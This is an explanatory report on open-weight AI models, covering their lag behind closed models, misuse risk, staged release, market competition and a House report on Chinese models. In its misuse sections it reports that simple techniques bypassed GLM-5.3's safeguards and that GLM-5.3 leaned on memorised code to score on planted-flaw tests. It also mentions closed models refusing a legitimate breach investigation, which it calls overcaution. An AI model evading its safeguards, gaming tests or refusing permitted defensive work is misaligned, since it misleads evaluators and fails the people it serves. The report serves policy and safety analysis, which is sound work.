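Distillation also has limits that extra effort may not remove, because a student model can learn only from the outputs its teacher model provides. Closed developers can hide their models' reasoning, offer their best models only to selected customers, or not release them at all. They also object to copying without permission, which Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing. A teacher model that refuses to write attack code provides no examples of it, which may be one reason K3 was closer to the frontier in web design than in hacking.

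Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers use more reinforcement learning. A model learns to carry out long tasks largely from its own attempts, so its developer needs practice environments and the compute to run them. Training on a stronger model's successful attempts is a useful start, but it gives the weaker model little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

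### Whether the lag moves in cycles

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that the gap widens and narrows over time. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a closed developer pulls ahead with a new approach, and others then work out what it did and catch up. The researchers tested models from each era on benchmarks typical of that era, then measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era.

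In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on the combined tests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024. In the reasoning era, R1 began 12.1 points behind, and an updated R1 caught up 8.5 months after o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

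The cycles are plausible, and they would explain why the analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest lag around R1's release in January 2025 and a growing lag since. The halving is much less certain, because it rests on three catch-ups and depends on the starting model. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' own tests. The estimated lag for the reasoning era depends just as much on the choice of tests. On Raschka's index, R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months, but on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, no open model had caught up after 11 months.

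Extrapolating a shrinking lag has already failed once. In June 2026, Dborin examined in *Prediction* a popular chart of the lag on another Artificial Analysis index. The chart's trend line reached zero on 3 December 2026, although the average lag across 18 benchmarks was flat at just under five months. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on 3 December. A similar extrapolation from Mozilla's figures would close the gap in about 11 months, with the time horizons of open models doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5.

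Lambert expects open models to stay 6 to 9 months behind. Closed developers may also be gaining an advantage that is harder to copy than a published method or a model's answers. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests they could run reinforcement learning directly on their users' feedback. A company whose models run mostly on other people's servers sees much less of that feedback. The leading companies can also run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make more of its own chips.

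Compute alone does not determine the lag, because developers also choose whether to publish their weights. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud companies, yet Ergo is about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. If a leading closed developer released the weights of its best model, the lag would immediately fall to zero without any change in who owns the chips.

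## Whether open release makes misuse more likely

When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, people with harmful aims can download it too. How much extra harm they do depends on what they could have used instead and on what defenders do with the same model.

### From a download to a harm

Misuse takes several steps, and a failure at any of them prevents the harm.

| Step | What could stop it | What changes once the weights are public |
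|---|---|---|
| Get a working copy | The cost of chips, or a host that checks its customers | The developer no longer chooses who has the model |
| Get the model to help | Trained refusals, filters and monitoring | Users can run the model without them |
| Receive help that is good enough | Gaps in what the model knows or can do | The gaps remain unless somebody trains the model further |
| Carry out the rest of the plan | Lack of skill, money or materials, or the police | Very little |
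| Get past the target's defences | Security updates, vaccines, backups | Defenders can use the model too |

Tse and colleagues expect misuse of models as large as Kimi K3 to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because these models need so many chips. But less skilled people don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, since a professional team can do it and put the modified version online for anyone with suitable hardware. Tse and colleagues think hosting companies and download sites are the main remaining places to check users' identities and watch for abuse.

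Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Users sometimes get around the safeguards of closed models too, but the provider can notice this, fix the weakness and ban the account. Some open-weight models are also released with weak safeguards. CAISI reports that in the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

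The clearest harm from open weights so far is synthetic child sexual abuse material. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. Because the model's output is itself the harm, a lack of other skills or materials stops very few people. A computer break-in or a biological attack requires much more than a model's output, so other people have more chances to prevent it.

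### Marginal risk

Criminals who use an open-weight model might have managed just as well with something else, so their use of it doesn't prove that its release increased crime. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues for measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

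Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of attack, and 2% succeed with existing tools. A new open-weight model then raises the success rate to 3% and attracts another 200 attackers. Defenders may also use the model, and the table shows what happens if they stop none, a quarter or half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| Situation | Successful attacks a year | Marginal effect of the release |
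|---|---|---|
| No release | 20 | |
| Release, defenders stop none | 36 | +16 |
| Release, defenders stop a quarter | 27 | +7 |
| Release, defenders stop half | 18 | −2 |

These invented numbers show why the two sides can agree on what a model does and still disagree about releasing it. A demonstration that the model helps attackers is evidence only for the 3% figure, not for the 2% they would have achieved anyway or the share that defenders would stop.

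Researchers seldom have all the figures needed to measure how much open release adds to the risk of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing studies were not good enough to establish this marginal risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons or several other kinds of misuse. Tse and colleagues believe that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

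It is hard to decide how to count closed models in the baseline. An open model that can write exploits (code that uses software flaws to break into systems) adds nothing for attackers who can already get a closed model to write them. But if the closed model's provider blocks most attackers, the open model adds a good deal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a different objection, which Tse and colleagues repeat. Each release may add an acceptably small risk, but these increases can compound into a large one. If ten successive releases each raise the number of successful attacks by 5%, the number ends up 63% higher. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, because each would be comparing its model with the previous one.

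Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend in risk. These reviews would reveal whether small increases were adding up, but not who should act. If ten developers in turn each added 5% to the risk, the tenth could prevent only its own 5% by withholding its model. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, but judging a policy on all releases requires a comparison with the risk at a fixed date, or in a world where nobody releases such models.

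### The evidence on GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has become the main test case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai deliberately improved the model's ability to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. On the company's own figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third, behind both, on ExploitBench, which requires a model to develop exploits for real flaws.

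Anthropic then ran its own tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. The model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). A difference of six is too small to show which model is better. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of this ability.

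The same researchers tested safeguards in simulated misuse. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues judge that the release significantly increases what malicious users can do, but add that defenders can benefit from it too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so independent results are valuable. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Kimi K3, released a month earlier, had failed to produce the most serious kind of browser exploit, so GLM-5.3 seems to be a large step for an open-weight model.

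Irregular, a security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). One success shows that the model can complete a scenario but not how reliably, which would also matter to an attacker.

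Another Irregular experiment suggests that some tests exaggerate the model's skill. The researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it has memorized, but this helps much less when the flaw was already in the original. High scores on planted flaws therefore don't guarantee similar success on real software. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the comparison between open and closed models may be more reliable than either score.

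Epoch AI's October study used real flaws rather than planted ones. Developers of open-source software often publish the code for a security fix before the updated program reaches users, and the fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Skilled people could already do this work, but a model that does it at that price makes it affordable for many more of them and shortens the time defenders can safely take to deliver an update.

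All of these results concern ability, and there is much less evidence of actual attacks. Citing an essay by Nathan Lambert, Blanco reports that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. A closed provider can search its records for abuse, but Z.ai has no records of what people do with private copies of GLM-5.3.

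The same difficulty applies to news reports of attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026. To count the attacks as a harm of open release, investigators would have to show that the attackers relied on an open-weight model and could not have done as well with another tool.

### Why biology is different

Biological misuse differs from hacking mainly in how long defence takes. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days and send the fix to every user at once. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a dangerous virus with widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Such an effort involves developing a vaccine as well as making and distributing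 enough doses.

Someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, none of which a model supplies directly. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences, a measure that Tse and colleagues list among society's defences. A model that answers difficult questions may therefore increase the risk much less than its test scores suggest.

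But models are also getting better at advising on practical work. Zhang reports that in August 2025 the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of estimated human expert level on questions about unwritten laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Users could run an open-weight model of the same ability without such safeguards. CAISI found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, even before anyone modified it.

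Marginal risk is also hard to use because the worst outcomes are so severe. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000. That adds an average of ten deaths a year, but no experiment could detect such a small change, and it would almost certainly produce no attack for decades. The absence of biological attacks so far is therefore weak evidence about this kind of risk. Getting proof of harm before restricting a release, or proof of safety before allowing one, would take a long time.

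### Whether openness helps defenders more

In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the security company CrowdStrike, signed an open letter supporting open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the published text of the letter, accepts that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. With open models, many teams can look for flaws at once. The letter adds that closed models can be breached or misused too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

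The signatories can cite the experience of Hugging Face, itself a signatory and the main site for downloading open-weight models. According to Axios, it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after American models declined to help. Investigators often have to examine an attacker's code, so a safeguard that blocks requests about malicious code will block their requests too. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 without another company deciding whether its purpose was legitimate.

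The case shows that overcautious safeguards can do harm. It is weaker evidence for publishing the weights of the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was useful despite being well behind the frontier in hacking. A closed developer could also solve the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version. Anthropic did something close to this with Project Glasswing, its limited release of Mythos Preview, in which trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. With this approach, the developer decides whom to trust, and it is less likely to choose a small firm or a hospital in a poor country than a large software company.

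Amodei agrees with much of the letter but disputes the claim that wide access necessarily favours defence. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and that testing before release should decide the question for each kind of danger. Zhang gives the usual reason for doubting that defenders have the advantage, which is that an attacker needs only one working exploit, whereas a defender has to protect against every possible one. Unreliable models add to the attacker's advantage, because an attacker can discard failed attempts but a defender hesitates to let an error-prone model change a system people depend on.

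However, defenders also have advantages in software. They have their own source code and design documents, can test a program for as long as they like before publishing it, and can release one fix for all users. An attacker who finds the same flaw a week later cannot exploit it on systems that have installed the fix. The balance depends more on whether defenders can find and fix flaws first than on who has the better model.

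### When the lag is long enough

The capability lag could give defenders time to prepare. In hacking, UK AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly defenders can find the flaws that a new model can exploit, write the fixes, ship them and get users to install them.

Suppose defenders start using a new closed model on the day it appears. They take two months to find the flaws, one to write and ship the fixes, and three more to get most users to install them. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives seven months after the closed one, defenders finish a month before it does. If it arrives after four months, attackers have two months in which many systems are still exposed. Halving the installation time would reduce those two months to about two weeks.

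Defenders' preparation time starts when they get access to the closed model, which may be long before the public does. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about five months before its September report on GLM-5.3, so Glasswing's participants had between four and five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. By the example's timetable, they would have finished fixing most of the flaws they had found, but many users would not yet have installed the fixes. Epoch AI's Firefox result shows that publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it.

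The systems at greatest risk are updated much less often than average. Hospital equipment or factory controls may go years without an update, while a browser can update itself overnight. A lag of months would not protect those slower systems unless their owners disconnected them or shielded them in some other way. Defenders also have to start again with each new model, which may find flaws that the last one missed. They could gradually get ahead if software companies ran the best available model on all new code before shipping it, because attackers would then have fewer flaws to find.

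The lag helps defenders less in biology than in hacking. If a defence takes several years to develop and distribute, seven months of warning is only slightly better than four. The lag is useful mainly for preparations that don't depend on the particular disease, such as screening DNA orders. A release policy that is reasonable for hacking may therefore be too permissive for biology.

### Testing for the worst case

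Before it publishes a model's weights, a developer can try to find out what misusers could do with them. Tse and colleagues argue that the test should cover the most dangerous version of the model that a capable outsider could produce, because the version with safeguards is only one of many that people will use. They cite research showing that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with the model's size.

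Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers played the part of a well-resourced attacker. They raised the larger model's ability in biology and hacking as far as they could and compared the result with existing models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the modified model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its threshold for high risk. Zhang gives the gap on laboratory know-how and troubleshooting as only 1.2 percentage points. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which people could already download, did about as well.

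OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss after concluding that the model might add slightly to the biological capability available from open models but would not substantially advance it. This is close to the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. However, small increases in risk can add up when each release is compared with earlier ones. The marginal risk of gpt-oss looked small because R1-0528 and Kimi K2 were already available, and gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer.

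A worst-case test covers only the methods its testers think of and have the resources to try. Other people may find better methods after the release, when the developer can no longer respond. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic had a similar problem with a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that the model could help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

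Zhang proposes that developers specify in advance the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skill, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model that gives a novice no useful help might still save an experienced team months, so saying that it "passed" means little without this information. The proposal would make tests easier to compare but no better at proving safety.

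### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards that developers add after pre-training have not proved durable in models with released weights. Tse and colleagues report that many methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model only hide it, and that flawed tests have made some safeguards appear stronger than they were. The most promising alternative is to filter that knowledge out of the training data.

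O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether filtering dangerous biological text out of training data keeps models from learning it later. They trained models with about 7 billion weights, then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training, and they did equally well on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question or found with a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who couldn't find the right material themselves.

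These results may not hold for frontier models, which are hundreds of times larger and might infer missing facts from the remaining data. One version of filtering failed on gpt-oss, which suggests that details of the method matter. Hacking is a more basic problem for filtering because finding flaws in code is part of being a good programmer, whereas a developer can remove much of virology and still have a good programming assistant. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and GLM-5.3 illustrates the difficulty, since Z.ai wanted the model to find vulnerabilities.

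Modular training might avoid some of the waste. The developer designs pre-training so that a chosen ability collects in a separate part of the model, then releases the model without that part. One training run could then produce both a complete model for verified users and a safer one for everyone else. Amodei describes recent work on this by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising. Tse and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated the approach only at small scale, and it would have the same problem as filtering wherever harmful and useful skills overlap.

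### Releasing in stages

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 until after its safety evaluation. It first gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled settings, then widened access. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai also said only verified users would get the model's most sensitive security functions.

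The planned two-week delay was long enough to catch an obvious fault in the model and warn a few software companies, but far too short for defenders to find vulnerabilities, fix them and install the fixes. Verification also could not restrain people who downloaded the weights later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Anthropic tested the model a month after the release and found that simple techniques usually defeated its safeguards, so the staged release seems to have delayed access to the model's abilities more than it prevented it.

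A longer delay would do more. Keeping the weights private for six months while defenders used the hosted model would have roughly doubled the time that Glasswing's participants had, and given the same chance to companies Anthropic had not selected. But Z.ai would have lost some of the attention that an open release brings, and another developer might have published a similar model in the meantime.

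In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer that keeps control of a model can use monitoring and bans to reduce some of the risk. Under the framework, developers consider four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, the worst it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. They then classify the release as green, yellow, or red. They can release a green model with ordinary precautions, but they restrict or stage access to a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one.

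These checks should be more thorough for more capable models. Models that exceed the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, while those well below it would need much less, which would spare small developers most of the cost. A model's zone can also change as society's defences improve, so a release that is too dangerous now might be acceptable later.

Nobody has shown that the framework prevents harm. Its use is voluntary, and it relies on judgement, with no formula for weighing the four factors. It presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice without mentioning how easily Anthropic's testers got past the model's safeguards. A stricter reading of the framework's rules, under which a developer should judge a model by the worst that outsiders can do with it, might have led Z.ai to wait longer.

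Each of these measures reduces the total risk only if the developers of the strongest open-weight models adopt it, and most of those developers are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should therefore develop safer open models and share its methods, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Filtering training data is a method worth sharing for biology, but developers have so far found no reliable way to publish a model that helps defenders against hacking without also helping attackers.

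## What open release does to competition and the race to build AGI

A developer that keeps a model's weights private decides who may sell access to it and at what price. Once the weights are public, any company with suitable chips can sell access.

### Why prices fall

Suppose a host rents a chip for $2 an hour and the chip produces 2 million tokens an hour, so each million tokens costs $1. A host with no competitors could charge whatever customers would pay, say $10. Once others offer the same model, a host that charges $10 loses customers to one that charges $8, and hosts keep undercutting each other until the price is only a little above $1. The price doesn't have to cover the cost of training, because the hosts never paid it.

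In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied prices on the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, and open models cost $0.23. Sixteen companies sold DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, so extra sellers lower a model's price only if they set their own prices.

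The link between hosts and prices is weaker than this suggests. Among open models, the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that logarithm. Small models are also cheap to run and may attract more hosts for that reason.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. The number of hosts rose from 27 to 90 during 2025. The price of matching the best models of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) suggests competition as a cause of such falls, but more efficient models and chips also lowered costs.

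Open weights do not guarantee a low price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares the two models' launch prices. R1's output cost $2.19 per million tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. K3's cost $15, against $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used many tokens per task. Running one set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with Sol and $712 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. K3 is expensive to run, and because its licence requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot, its price can stay above cost even with several sellers.

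### Who uses open-weight models

In mid-2025 open models handled 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter and earned 4% of the revenue, although they scored about 90% as well as closed models on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. After adjusting for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63 to 88% less than closed ones. They do not claim that openness caused the difference.

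They also calculate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open ones that were cheaper and did better on benchmarks. This probably overstates the waste. They extrapolate from a marketplace with about 1% of the market, and the calculation ignores everything customers value besides price and benchmark scores. Taboga lists some of the omissions, including tools built around the model, reliable service, a supplier that accepts legal liability, and the cost of rebuilding software that already works. Open models also tend to do better on public tests than on private ones.

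Customers seem to switch hosts more readily than models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one host of a model cut its price by 1%, use of the model through that host rose by slightly more than 1%. Across different models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, according to *State of AI* (2026). These figures may partly reflect other differences between hosts and models, but they are consistent with customers treating copies of the same model, but not different models, as interchangeable.

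Usage then shifted sharply in 2026. Taboga estimates weekly traffic on OpenRouter, counting only closed models for the four American companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

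The four companies lost most of their share while their traffic nearly tripled in six months. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts open-weight models at 69% of the tokens in a 2026 snapshot, but at the average prices of 2025, those tokens would bring in only about 22% of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and large companies often buy directly from developers, so closed models probably have a larger share of the whole market than of OpenRouter's traffic.

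Most of the growth in open models has gone to Chinese developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese ones by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. Qwen alone had 942 million. Alibaba later reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026), over three times the pace Lambert and Brand measured in February. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated software may download a small model thousands of times, while a company serving millions of people may download a large one once.

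### Why companies give weights away, and why some stop

A company can profit from a free model if it sells something people need to use the model. NVIDIA publishes its Nemotron models and sells the chips that run both them and competing models. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and rents out computers. Taboga compares this with the history of Linux, the free operating system that Microsoft first fought and later supported on its cloud service. Cheaper software increased demand for the computers and services around it.

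Companies without such a business have to hope for later rewards. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) models how developers choose how open to be and estimates that the short-term benefits cover less than half the costs. The rest must be justified by longer-term aims, such as getting other developers used to building on the company's models.

Release can also weaken rivals, including other companies that publish open-weight models. After Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, shares in Z.ai fell 35% and those in MiniMax fell 17%, while Alibaba's fell less than 1%. Z.ai and MiniMax also publish open-weight models but, unlike Alibaba, have no large cloud or shopping business to rely on. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell 2% and 5%. Taboga warns that these price movements don't isolate the effect of K3, because companies were reporting earnings, investors were already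 revaluing chip stocks and the conflict between the United States and Iran had escalated again.

Meta's stated reasoning about open release changed within a year. In a July 2024 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

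By then developers were already leaving Llama. Lambert and Brand report that its share of tokens among OpenRouter's ten most popular open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, though it may still have had some use outside the top ten. Meta released few open models over that year, but in July 2026 it signed the industry letter supporting open weights.

Zuckerberg gave safety as his reason for caution, but the commercial case for open release had also weakened. A company gains little influence from a free model that few people choose, and the more it spends on training, the more it gives to competitors who download the model. A company that releases weights openly out of self-interest can stop when its interests change, and people who use those weights have no right to the next version.

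### Whether release spreads power

Open weights clearly spread the ability to use and adapt AI. Lambert and Brand count the models people make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting a published one, and find that by February 2026 about 70% started from Chinese models. Few of these people could have trained the original. For the same reason, Lambert expects governments that want their own AI industries to begin with open models.

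The ability to train a leading model from scratch has spread much less. Training one still takes chips, data and specialists that few companies have, and downloading a finished model provides none of them. Interconnects therefore expects the leading closed developers to become an oligopoly like today's cloud companies, while many firms each earn a small share of the money from open models. Distillation only partly makes up for the shortage of compute, and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* reports that the leading Chinese open-model developers still complain about it.

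Use of open models is concentrated too. Alibaba's Qwen models had 154 million downloads in February 2026, including automated ones, more than twice as many as the models of the next eight major developers combined. Alibaba's choices about languages, safeguards and model sizes therefore affect a very large number of products. Anyone can modify a copy, but most users have little reason to retrain a model that works.

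Open release removes some of a developer's power over users, but not all of it. Alibaba cannot switch off a Qwen model that a hospital runs on its own computers, or raise its price, as a closed developer could. But it can decide not to publish the next one. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, a hospital that kept the same model for two years would be 28 points behind the frontier, more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That might not matter for simple work, but users whose competitors gain from newer models depend on somebody continuing to pay for training and release the models openly.

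### The House report on Chinese models

Two committees of the US House of Representatives examined this question in a joint report on 20 November 2026. They began their investigation in April by writing to companies that use Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They also received classified briefings and met federal agencies, AI developers and academics.

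Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) sets out the evidence on three companies:

- Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on American computers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.
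- DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

The committees do not accuse the companies of breaking the law, and Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. In the latest ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, with six Chinese models ahead of it.

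The chairmen compare this with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they argue that China is using low prices and state support to create lasting dependence. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also point to new licences that require some large users to negotiate, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

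The evidence from DoorDash gives this claim only limited support. The company said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. Rural carriers had to remove physical equipment from their towers, whereas a company that reaches its models through a standard interface can often test a replacement the same day. It then has to check that the new model performs as well. Three companies are also a small sample, which the committees call illustrative.

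Supporters of open weights draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The letter that NVIDIA published argues that downloadable models protect customers from being locked in to a single provider, because customers keep their data and can run the model anywhere. Airbnb's arrangement fits this description. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out, however, that open weights replace a developer's fees with the cost of compute, engineers, maintenance and testing. A small company that relies on a host for all of this has swapped one supplier for another, though it can change hosts without changing models.

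The committees' concern about hidden origins is better supported. Companies can adapt a model and release it under a new name, as happened with Composer 2, and buyers may not know to test it for faults in the original. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Running such a model on American servers keeps the data in the United States but does not fix the fault. Taboga therefore recommends that governments treat a Chinese company's online service differently from a model that runs locally, and ordinary business uses differently from sensitive ones.

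Some of the committees' 12 recommendations follow this distinction. The committees want a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and systematic tests of Chinese models. They would ban Chinese models from federal systems, work on federal contracts and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for the government. They also want an American programme to build open-weight models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes the security expert Mark Montgomery, who doubts that companies will put safety ahead of a lower price. If he is right, a warning will change little unless American companies also have a good, cheap alternative. DoorDash's technology chief had said in July that a Moonshot model was both better and cheaper (Fortune, 2026).

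### Bostrom on short-term and long-term effects

Open release might also affect how quickly and carefully developers build AGI. In the best-known analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately considered several kinds of openness, including openness about code, scientific results, data, capabilities, safety methods and goals.

Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so charging for them keeps out people who could have used them at no extra cost. The main drawback is that companies may invest less if competitors can copy the results.

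Bostrom's longer-term worry is about the period when developers are close to building very powerful AI. Suppose making such a system safe takes an extra six months. A developer with a two-year lead can spend the six months and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to three months, it has to choose between safety and winning. Bostrom thought that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race in this way, but that openness about safety methods and goals was probably good in both the short and the long term. The overall judgement also depends on whose interests count. Faster progress could help people who would otherwise die before advanced AI arrives, but for future generations, avoiding a catastrophe matters much more than avoiding a delay.

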